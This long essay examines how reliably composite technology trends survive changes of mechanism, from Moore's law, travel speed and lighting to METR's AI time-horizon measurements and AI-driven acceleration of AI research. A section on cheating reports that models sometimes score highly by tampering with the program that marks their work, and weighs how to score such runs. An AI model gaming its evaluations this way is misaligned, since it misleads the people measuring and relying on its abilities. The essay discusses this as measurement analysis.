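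Armstrong's treatment of ignorance is harder to defend. The 2014 paper cites the lack of agreement about why Moore's law works as one reason it is so hard to break, even in imagination. Suppose historians discovered that the whole industry had depended for decades on one fragile lens maker. Moore's law would become easy to imagine breaking, although it had been just as fragile before the discovery. A trend can pass the test because it is robust or because nobody knows what it depends on, and the second possibility is serious for a composite trend with an unidentified driver.

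Armstrong put his case against Hanson and Kurzweil differently in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017), arguing that their models rest on very few data points, possibly chosen because they fit, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence. He added that we already have rough explanations for the rise of farming and of industry, and that these are local to each event and leave little room for a common cause. A commenter disagreed about the common cause, mentioning Hanson's suggestion that the last few transitions all involved changes in how innovations spread. Armstrong's objection about the number of data points does not depend on whether there was a common cause.

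A reader had raised the same point in 2012, suggesting that the number of trials accounted for all of Armstrong's verdicts. The Luther theory had one trial, Hanson's model had four and Moore's law had close to 25. *Outside View as Conversation-Halter* quotes a passage in which Hanson had spoken of "perhaps four" transitions. Another reader objected that Hanson and Kurzweil both include Moore's law in their data, so they must have at least as many trials as it does. A third answered that a trial of Hanson's model is a whole period of growth, or a transition between two of them, so extra data about chips don't add to the number of trials.

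The third reader's answer also applies to composite trends. The 25 trials of Moore's law are presumably doublings in the number of transistors on a chip. They are good evidence that chips tend to go on improving, but all of them happened within the integrated-circuit segment. Like 25 pupils from the same school, they have too much in common to be strong evidence about what will happen when another mechanism takes over.

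## Which other trends to compare with, and how they fared

Computing has changed mechanism too few times to show how often a trend survives such a change, so a forecaster will want cases from other technologies. Lamps, vehicles and particle accelerators have also gone through several mechanisms. The forecaster first has to decide which of these trends are relevant to computing, and the survival rate depends on which ones are included.

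### One question and several base rates

A base rate is the share of past cases in a class that turned out a certain way. A 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to both the class of 60-year-old smokers and the class of marathon runners, which have different death rates. Philosophers call the question of which rate applies to him the reference class problem. The standard statement of it is Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, which argues that the problem affects every main interpretation of probability. For example, someone who thinks of a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which statistics the belief should follow. Hájek responds by treating conditional probabilities, such as the chance of death given that someone smokes, as basic.

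Computing is now both a trend in information technology and a trend whose devices are close to a physical limit, and probability theory doesn't determine which of these classes to compare it with. Suppose that eight of ten trends in information technology continued with a successor technology, but only three of ten trends close to a physical limit did, and that two trends belong to both classes. These totals are possible whether both of those two trends continued or both ended. The base rates of the two classes therefore don't determine the base rate for trends that belong to both.

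The usual advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. But narrower classes have fewer members, and the narrowest class for the integrated circuit contains only its own replacement by another technology, which hasn't happened yet.

One defensible reference class for whether computing will find a successor to the integrated circuit is earlier changes of mechanism in computing. Kurzweil lists four, and all succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives a probability of 5/6, or 83 per cent.

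Another defensible class is long performance trends, from any field, that spanned several mechanisms. Some of these have stalled for decades, so comparing with them justifies a much less confident answer.

Forecasts of new technology are a third class. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that, in a set of forecasts made in 1967, about 80 per cent of those for computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50 per cent in all other fields. A forecast of DNA computing could go in either group, since it concerns computers but depends on progress in biochemistry.

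Averaging the answers doesn't help, because the average depends on which classes the forecaster thought to include. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can check its predictions against thousands of deaths, in many overlapping classes, and correct them where they are wrong. A forecaster can't do this for the replacement of the integrated circuit, which will happen at most once.

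### The quarrel over the outside view

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about reference classes on a mailing list three years before their 2008 debate. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) claimed that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. He thought an outside view needed cases that were close to independent draws from a single population.

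Hanson replied that comparisons can be useful under much weaker conditions. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented, and checking how often those events happened and how long they took. One could then adjust the estimate for other features of each prediction.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show when he chose it. He asked why Hanson had not used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "N". He also argued that nobody had a ready-made list of the cases, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember those that suited their thesis. He wanted to keep the term "outside view" for cases where the class is obvious and one can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing. He declined to define "obvious", because people would then argue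 over each part of the definition.

Student essays are the kind of case Yudkowsky had in mind. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished. A forecaster could have ignored their plans and made a good prediction from their usual finishing time. There is no such record for the successor to the integrated circuit, so Yudkowsky's complaint applies to it with some force.

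Yudkowsky later called this kind of argument "reference class tennis". He said, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Debate, Again*, that Kurzweil's favourite class was "things that go by Moore's Law". Hanson replied there that he treated past transitions only as a weak starting point. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but overall growth had suddenly and lastingly sped up only three times. He therefore thought that one more factor, such as machines that can redesign themselves, was unlikely to cause another jump.

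This argument has its own reference class problem, because the base rate depends on how finely one divides history into factors. Hanson prefers categories that economists have already tested, which makes it harder to invent a class to suit a conclusion, although one can still choose which researchers' categories to use.

Another proposal is that a good causal model would end the dispute by making it unnecessary to decide which cases belong in the same class. Goodhart's law, for instance, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schools that gain money from higher test scores find ways to raise the scores without teaching any better. Knowing why this happens also shows where it won't happen. A central bank can target national output because no single shoe factory would falsify its sales in the hope of changing interest rates.

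Nobody has a comparable model for composite trends, which would need to explain what makes successor technologies arrive. But even partial knowledge of the causes can show which past cases are more relevant, and that is a good reason to study the cases in detail before counting them.

### Travel speed

In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (1961), the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine described a composite trend for the speed of travel. It began with a person running at 10 mph in 30,000 BC and a horse at 30 mph in 2000 BC. Train speeds rose from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905, and airplane speeds from 30 mph in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s. Stine noticed the same succession of S-curves that Kurzweil later described in computing.

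According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the curve in 1953. They used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave the Earth for good, soon afterwards. Sputnik reached orbit in October 1957. The forecast was far better than much expert opinion. Even after Sputnik, the director of a well-known planetarium didn't expect a crewed trip to the Moon until about 2000. But Stine described the forecast eight years later, when he knew it had come true, and the airplane's successor, the rocket, already existed in 1953, since Germany had fired large ones during the war.

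Stine then extended the curve himself. It bent upward even on a logarithmic axis, and he concluded that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982", if not sooner. He admitted he had no idea how, but took the curve as evidence that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming within twenty years.

Between the first airplane and Apollo 10 in 1969, the record for the fastest human travel doubled about every seven years, reaching about 24,800 mph. The astronauts of Artemis II, who flew round the Moon in April 2026, officially fell 130 mph short of that, according to Dawn's *Artemis astronaut describes charring on heat shield* (2026). One of them said the screens on board had shown 29,839 mph and that NASA might revise its figure. Even if he was right, the record rose by only a fifth in 57 years. If it had kept doubling at the earlier pace, Artemis II would have travelled at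 about eight million mph.

So a successor to the airplane arrived in time and improved faster than the old rate, but no successor to the chemical rocket has carried a crew. The reason is simple enough that an engineer could have given it in 1961. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, a rocket's gain in speed is

v = u × ln(m₀/m₁),

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ its mass at the start and m₁ its mass once the fuel has gone. The best chemical fuels give a u of about 4.5 kilometres per second. To gain 11 kilometres per second, a rocket must start out about 11 times as heavy as it finishes. To gain 22, it must start out about 130 times as heavy. There was also little demand for more speed, since a crew doesn't need to go any faster to reach the Moon.

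Other measures of speed give different results. IFLScience's *Artemis II was expected to break several records* gives the uncrewed Parker Solar Probe's speed as 394,736 mph, about sixteen times the Apollo record. But the probe reached that speed by falling towards the Sun after passes by Venus had adjusted its orbit, not through a new kind of engine. Its speed is also measured relative to the Sun, which everyone on Earth already orbits at about 67,000 mph.

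Airplanes cut Atlantic crossing times far below the earlier trend, but the fastest passenger service has since become slower. Resilience's *Ruthless extrapolation* finds that the speed of crossings improved by 1.2 per cent a year for a few hundred years. At that rate, a crossing would take 37 hours today. Airliners take about seven hours. Concorde took about three and a half, but it stopped flying in 2003 and nothing as fast has replaced it.

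Stine was also writing while airspeed records were rising unusually fast. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* calculates that the airplane record rose by an average of 16 mph a year until just before 1956, then by 129 mph a year until 1965. An American SR-71 set a record of 2,193 mph in 1976 that stood for decades.

In *STINE*, Broderick (1997) dismissed Stine's graphs as "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". *PREDICTION*, an online post from about the same time, calls the speed forecast "deeply flawed". Broderick's description is accurate, but it applies equally to the Air Force's 1953 curve, which worked, so the differences between the devices can't by themselves explain why one forecast succeeded and the other failed. The Air Force was forecasting four years ahead and knew which device would come next, whereas Stine was forecasting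 21 years ahead and did not.

Some people still hope the trend will resume. The Technium, a technology blog, describes a chart shown at a conference by George Whitesides, then head of the spaceflight company Virgin Galactic. The chart shows top speed levelling off in recent decades, but reaching the speed of light by 2060 if tenfold gains resumed. According to the blog, people at the conference proposed many ways to achieve such gains, all with obvious weaknesses.

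### The price of light

Nordhaus, whose computing figures go back to manual calculation, also studied lighting in a 1996 paper. He measured light in lumen-hours so that he could compare a candle with an electric lamp. In 1800, an average worker had to work more than five hours to buy 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more than a 60-watt filament bulb gives in an hour. By 1992, less than half a second of work bought as much light from a compact fluorescent lamp. The light that an hour's work could buy had doubled about every twelve years.

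That average includes a sixty-year pause in the efficiency of household lamps. Edison's early bulbs gave about 2.6 lumens per watt, and tungsten bulbs gave about 12 by 1920. Ordinary bulbs gave hardly any more by 1980. A filament shines because it is hot, and even near tungsten's melting point it gives off most of its energy as invisible heat.

Fluorescent tubes, several times as efficient as filament bulbs, went on sale in the late 1930s. Offices and factories adopted them, but most households kept filament bulbs until compact fluorescent lamps and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) became good and cheap enough, mostly after 2000. Whether the filament's successor came in time therefore depends on which customers you consider. Household light kept getting cheaper during those decades, largely because electricity did, so the composite trend continued for a reason unrelated to the lamp.

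The LED did not continue at the old rate either. Shiltsev cites Haitz's law, under which the cost per lumen of an LED falls tenfold every decade. The cost therefore halves about every three years, four times as fast as Nordhaus's long average, although Haitz's law covers only the price of the lamp, not the electricity. Efficiency will probably not keep up this pace, because the best white LEDs already give about 200 lumens per watt and no lamp can give good white light at much more than 350.

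### Particle accelerators

Physicists have plotted the energy of particle accelerators since the mid-20th century, on a chart named after Stanley Livingston. Early machines pushed particles through one large voltage. The cyclotron used a magnetic field to bend particles round so that they crossed a smaller voltage many times. The synchrotron strengthens its field as the particles speed up, which keeps them on a ring of fixed size. A collider fires two beams at each other. Each new machine typically reached two to seven times the energy of the one before. Shiltsev's figures imply that energy doubled about every three years for proton machines and every three and a half for electron machines.

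For several decades, successors arrived in time to keep up the pace, but growth then slowed. The Tevatron began colliding beams at 1.8 trillion electronvolts (TeV) in the mid-1980s and remained the most powerful machine for about 25 years. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva reached 7 TeV in 2010, about four times as much, whereas doubling every three years would have required an increase of about 250-fold. Some versions of the chart convert a collider's energy into the energy a single beam would need to do the same job when hitting a fixed target. By that measure, the increase was about 15-fold, still far short of 250-fold. The LHC reached 13.6 TeV in 2022.

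The LHC is a larger machine of the same kind as the Tevatron, so it doesn't count as a change of mechanism. In a ring, the energy of each beam is roughly

E = 0.3 × B × R,

with E in TeV, the magnetic field B in teslas and the bending radius R in kilometres. Someone who wants twice the energy must either double the strength of the magnets or build a ring twice as large. The United States had begun a ring 87 kilometres round that would have reached 40 TeV, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 as its cost rose. Physicists have a possible successor, in which waves in an electrically charged gas accelerate particles over very short distances, but nobody has built a high-energy collider that way.

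Particle accelerators are a useful comparison for computing because the money ran out while the next machine was still physically possible. But they have few buyers, and governments have to pay for each one in advance, while chip makers can pay for the next generation out of sales of the present one. This is some reason to give accelerators less weight as a precedent, as long as the chip market keeps growing.

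### Computing since 2010

By 2003 Kurzweil was predicting that three-dimensional circuits made of carbon nanotubes, tiny rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, would replace flat silicon chips. The prediction about three-dimensional circuits has partly come true. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, and some processors have extra memory on top, but these layers are still made of silicon. Nanotube computers are still experimental. Researchers at Stanford built one with 178 transistors in 2013, and a team at MIT built one with about 14,000 in 2019, when commercial processors had billions.

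So no successor to the integrated circuit has come. But the integrated circuit has kept improving for longer than Kurzweil expected, so the trend has not yet stopped as the speed record did. It has slowed, though. Kurzweil's 2001 formula requires computing per dollar to improve about 44,000-fold between 2010 and 2025. If it doubled every two and a half years, in line with recent estimates, it improved 64-fold.

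The formula also predicts a level, which for 2025 is 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card went on sale that January for $1,999, or roughly $1,050 in 1999 dollars. It can do about 10¹⁴ standard 32-bit calculations per second, so the formula's prediction is nearly 500 times too high. Nvidia also advertises a figure of about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, which counts calculations on very short numbers and assumes that the chip can skip many zeros. The prediction is about 15 times too high even by that figure, and the card's price doesn't include the rest of the computer.

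### Why these cases give no base rate

The success rate of these trends depends on whether one counts whole trends or each change of technology within them. Travel speed went from running to horses, trains, airplanes and rockets, but no successor to rockets came. That is a success rate of 80 per cent if each change is counted, with the missing successor as the one failure, but the trend as a whole counts as a failure. Any trend will fail eventually, so a base rate also needs a time limit.

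The larger problem is that these trends come to mind because of how they turned out. Computing is famous because its trend lasted, and Stine's speed curve is still mentioned because it failed so badly. Hardly anyone writes about a trend that survived one change of mechanism and then slowly petered out. Survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by its surviving members, would make composite trends look too reliable, while a taste for cautionary tales would have the opposite effect. A forecaster who doesn't know which effect is stronger can't tell whether the famous cases are too encouraging or too discouraging.

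Scientific collections have similar problems. Shiltsev lists progress rates for eleven kinds of system, from supercomputers to the search for planets around other stars. He chose them because they had shown exponential growth, so we can't use the list to estimate how often such growth occurs or continues. His series for fusion reactors, which improved faster than transistor counts, covers 1969 to 1999.

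### Lists fixed in advance

A fair sample of trends would have to come from a list made before the outcomes were known. Forecasting handbooks from the 1960s are a promising source. *Technological forecasting in perspective* (Jantsch, 1967) surveyed the field for the OECD, and Robert Ayres's *Technological Forecasting and Long-Range Planning* followed in 1969. Ayres defended envelope curves, and in *Turning Point* (Ayres, 2006) he still gave inertia, the idea that past trends are more likely than not to continue, as the strongest argument for expecting economic growth to go on.

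Researchers could take every composite trend from all such handbooks of one decade, including the obscure ones. Before looking up what happened, they would write down what counts as a successor, how long a gap they will allow and how close the new rate must be to the old one. People who didn't know the purpose of the study could then do the scoring. The handbook authors will have preferred trends that had held up well until then, but this does no harm, because anyone extending a trend today does the same and the authors couldn't select trends by what came next.

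Such a study would still give only a rough answer. If 18 of 30 trends survived, the 95 per cent interval for the true survival rate would run from about 42 to 78 per cent. The interval would be wider if the trends were not independent, and many trends of the 1960s depended on the same cheap oil and military budgets.

Stine's article provides a very small sample of this kind. Besides speed, he listed six curves and claimed all of them would shoot up towards infinity before 2000. Two, the shortening of historical cycles and the growing amount that young people must learn, are too vague to score. The other four appear here alongside speed.

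| Curve | Stine's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of crewed vehicles | Near-infinite by 1982 | No official increase since 1969 |
| Energy under one person's control | The output of the Sun by 1981 | Nothing remotely close |
| Life expectancy | Unlimited for people born after 2000, barring accidents | Higher, but still limited |
| Population | No room left on Earth early in the 21st century | Growth has slowed since the 1960s |
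| Circuits in a computer | Possibly four billion, his figure for the brain, by 1970 | Reached two to four decades late |

None of Stine's five projections came true on time, and only the number of circuits in a computer kept growing roughly exponentially. However, population and life expectancy don't measure the performance of a series of devices, so at most three of the five are composite trends. Stine was also trying to shock his readers and extended every curve as steeply as he could. His list is better evidence against projecting accelerating growth than against expecting new technologies to succeed old ones.

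Albright's study comes closest to a fair sample. It examined the 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. One of them, quoted in Management Today's *Back to the future again* (1989), was the cheap design and production of "one of a kind" items with the help of computers. Kahn and Wiener couldn't drop the failures afterwards, so the gap between their success rates, 80 per cent in computing and under 50 per cent elsewhere, is more informative than any collection of famous cases. But they predicted that particular innovations would appear, and most of these could arrive without any change of mechanism, so the success rates don't measure how often composite trends survive.

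Albright attributes the gap to steady trends towards more capable and cheaper computers, which were already apparent in 1967. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends. But in 1967 the speed of travel also seemed to be rising steadily. Crewed spaceflight was six years old, the first Apollo landing was two years away, and engineers in Britain and France were building Concorde.

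## What composite trends support in forecasts of AI

Forecasters of AI have many steady trends to extend. Some extend the falling cost of computing to estimate when a cheap machine will match the human brain. Others extend AI systems' scores on tests. A hardware forecast can be wrong even if the cost of computing falls exactly as projected, because it also depends on an assumption about what the hardware will be able to do.

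### From cheap computing to a date

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is for 2029. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010), he expected researchers to have reverse-engineered the brain and built an AI that could pass as human by then, and he had a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. Neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to do either. According to the article, Kurzweil answered that Moore's law and the general acceleration of technology would remove the obstacles.

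He argues that by some date $1,000 will buy as many calculations per second as a brain performs, and that a machine that powerful will soon do what a brain does. The chart of computing is evidence about the price of computation, but it does not support the further premise that a given amount of computation yields a given ability.

Even the date at which hardware matches the brain depends on an estimate of the brain's computing speed, and estimates differ widely. Kurzweil's was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, while Moravec's was about 10¹⁴, 200 times lower. The gap is between seven and eight doublings, which take ten years at one doubling every sixteen months and 19 years at one every two and a half years. By Moravec's figure, Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card already matches a brain. Nobody thinks one such card can do everything a person can, so either his figure is too low or something besides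 hardware is missing.

The premise is least plausible if it means that ability grows in proportion to computation. Computing capacity that doubles every two years grows about 33 million-fold in fifty years. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) considers the claim that AI systems have become that much more intelligent over fifty years. He asks what notion of intelligence could make the claim both true and useful to the people who rely on it.

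A weaker version has good evidence behind it. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls steadily with the computation C that developers use to train it, roughly as

error = (C₀/C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. This held over many orders of magnitude, but for one method of training, and error in predicting text is only loosely related to whether a model can do somebody's job. At Kurzweil's rate, a brain performs about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 30 years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates that training GPT-4 took about as many, and GPT-4 could not do most of what a 30-year-old can.

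Better methods also reduce the computation that a given ability requires. Suppose that computing per dollar doubles every d years, that the requirement halves every h years, and that affordable hardware is now G doublings short. The two meet after

t = G / (1/d + 1/h) years.

If hardware must improve a thousandfold (ten doublings) and computing per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the wait is 25 years without any progress in methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the wait falls to a little over five years, and better methods account for about four-fifths of the progress. Developers can also spend more. A budget a hundred times larger provides the equivalent of more than six doublings at once. The forecast date therefore depends only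 in small part on the century-long trend in the cost of computing.

The 2029 forecast may still come true. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reported that people who held five-minute text conversations with GPT-4.5 and a human took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires much longer interviews. But developers got this far without reverse-engineering the brain, and on machines costing vastly more than $1,000, at a time when $1,000 bought far less computing than Kurzweil had projected. He could therefore win the bet and be right about the date without his premise having been tested.

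Kurzweil's record might persuade someone who trusts past accuracy more than arguments, but he scored it himself. Of the 108 predictions he counted in his 1999 book, he judged 89 entirely correct by the end of 2009 and another 13 essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum notes that he counted three-dimensional chips as common when they were still a niche product, and that he defended a prediction about displays in eyeglasses by pointing out that some existed.

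### Whether trends in AI performance are composite

Extending test scores avoids the premise about computation, since the scores measure ability directly, but it raises the question of what produced the scores. For several years developers improved language models mainly by training larger ones on more text. They then added reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning, so developers can also improve answers by using more computation on each one. Developers also gave the models tools, such as the ability to run programs and search the web.

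These methods have different limits. Training on text needs more text, reinforcement learning needs problems with answers that a computer can check, and longer reasoning makes every answer cost more. In that respect, a line through all of them is a composite trend. But the newer methods add to training on text, whereas transistors replaced vacuum tubes. A reasoning model still begins with training on text and runs on the same kind of chip and neural network. The AI record contains at most one or two changes of mechanism, so it provides even less evidence than the history of computing about how often such a trend survives a change.

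Epoch combines many tests into a single functional measure, its Capabilities Index. In its model, a system with capability C that takes a test of difficulty D has

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a reflects how sharply the test separates strong systems from weak ones. Epoch estimates all these numbers together, so it can compare two systems that never took the same test, provided that other systems took tests in common with each. The method joins segments in much the same way as calculations per dollar joins relays to chips. It also depends on the assumed curve, since a different one would stretch some parts of the scale relative to others and change every comparison of growth rates.

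Epoch found that the best score on this index rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. It also estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 scored higher.

Capability kept rising even when the input that had driven it fell, as the functional view would lead one to expect, because developers want capable systems and will use whatever works. A forecaster in 2024 who tied capability to the size of training runs would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5, while one who extended the index would have correctly expected it to be better. But anyone who fitted the line before April 2024 would have predicted only about half the growth that followed.

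Someone who holds the causal view would ask what changed in 2024 and how long it can continue. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about a different measure, attributes recent rapid progress to reinforcement learning and predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. Suppose, for example, that reinforcement learning starts at 1 per cent of a developer's computation and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows threefold. Its share reaches half after a little over three years. After that, it can hardly grow faster than the total, so any progress that depended on the tenfold growth should slow.

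This explanation gives the forecaster a reason to expect a change at a roughly known time, which extending the line cannot do. But the explanation is uncertain. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated break date. Such estimates are imprecise, so the gap doesn't refute the explanation, but several other things were also changing that year.

### Seven months or 89 days

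METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses ability in units of human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, which one can write as

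p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the *50 per cent time horizon*, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and β measures how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1. A horizon describes how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need.

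In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates with these doubling times.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (about 7 months) | about 4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | about 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | about 17-fold |

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of starting date. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes in the same table. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes five more doublings. At the three rates, that would happen in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027.

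A forecaster who thinks the trend holds for a function, whatever technology performs it, has some reason to prefer the long record. One who thinks reinforcement learning changed the pace has reason to prefer the short record, although it contains fewer models and its drift is therefore less certain. The long record combines old and new estimates, because METR could not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on its new tasks and used their old estimates instead. METR calls the result a "stitched" trend.

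METR fits an exponential because straight lines and hyperbolas fit the data on AI models released up to March 2025 much worse. It also rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowing and because tiny differences early in such a curve lead to very different ceilings. But the doubling time shrinks as the starting date moves later, as it would on an accelerating curve, and METR's comparison of curves did not include models released after March 2025.

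The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. Lower early estimates and higher late ones make the trend steeper, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, METR (2026) reported that leaving out its publicly available tasks would cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40 per cent. It also thought that uncertainty about how long people take to complete tasks might be inflating the best models' horizons by an amount it could not determine.

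*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found the doubling time much more stable than this might suggest. It changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The two results are compatible. Misjudging all the human times by the same proportion shifts every model's horizon equally and leaves the slope unchanged, but changing the mix of tasks can affect old and new models differently, which changes the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the slope.

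Trend forecasts in AI can also be too slow. *Think Fast* measured horizons for models that have to answer without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that these horizons could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* ran the same tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and estimated that its horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the limit of what the tests can measure, but even its lower limit of eight minutes was above the forecast for 2028.

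### Cheating and work that is hard to check

Sometimes a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that marks its work. METR looks for such runs and has to decide how to score them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has a horizon of 11.3 hours if the cheating runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. A third way of scoring them gives 71 hours. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, which is more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

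None of the options for scoring runs in which the model cheated is obviously right. Counting them as failures makes sense for an employer who wants finished work, but it can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Discarding the runs avoids that mistake, but the remaining runs may be unrepresentative, because a model might cheat mainly on tasks it finds hard. The two larger figures are also far above 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with that set of tasks. The slope of the latest part of the line depends heavily on which figure an analyst plots.

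The tasks also resemble what developers train for. *How to game the METR plot* argues that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that then mattered most, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which OpenAI had openly been targeting. The post argues that progress on the skills developers concentrate on may not carry over to others, though it doesn't accuse them of training for the plot.

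METR has since tried to widen the sample. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's newest results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the update as adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at work that required judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

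These results fit the causal view. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nearly all the tasks behind the original trend were checkable in this way. They are like the pieces in Kim's jade records, which all turned out to be jadeite. Many successes on checkable tasks are good evidence about the next checkable task, but showing that the success extends to choosing a research direction requires other evidence.

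In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the charts with records of real work inside AI companies. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The horizons he inferred from capability scores were 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because METR's human testers lack background knowledge of each task and may take up to ten times as long as an expert who knows the project.

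Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has risen far more slowly than the forecasts. Whether real work is falling behind depends partly on the chosen reliability level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of those ranges gives the following rough figures.

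| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50 per cent horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubled about every five months, close to the pace on METR's chart, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved. These numbers are extrapolated to lengths well below those of the tasks, so they are only indicative. But the same records could support both a claim of rapid progress and Naam's claim of slow progress, because agents improved a good deal on long tasks and still failed too often on short ones. Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers may also have given the agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

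### AI that does AI research

Human researchers produced all the earlier segments of these trends, and Yudkowsky cited this as a reason not to extend Moore's law past the arrival of faster minds. AI systems now do part of the work. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic measuring the effect, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main estimates. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on the company's own version of Epoch's index (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Allowing for other uncertainties, it put the true speed-up on well-defined tasks between 1.3 and 3. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI.

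METR considered other causes of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes it as confident that faster growth in training computation was not responsible. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Outsiders can't judge how strong this reasoning is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

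How the published part of the trend is read depends partly on the analyst's choices. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, followed by growth at the old rate. Adding the company's unreleased models makes that reading hard to maintain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart with different sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. A one-off jump and a lasting change of slope support very different forecasts for 2028.

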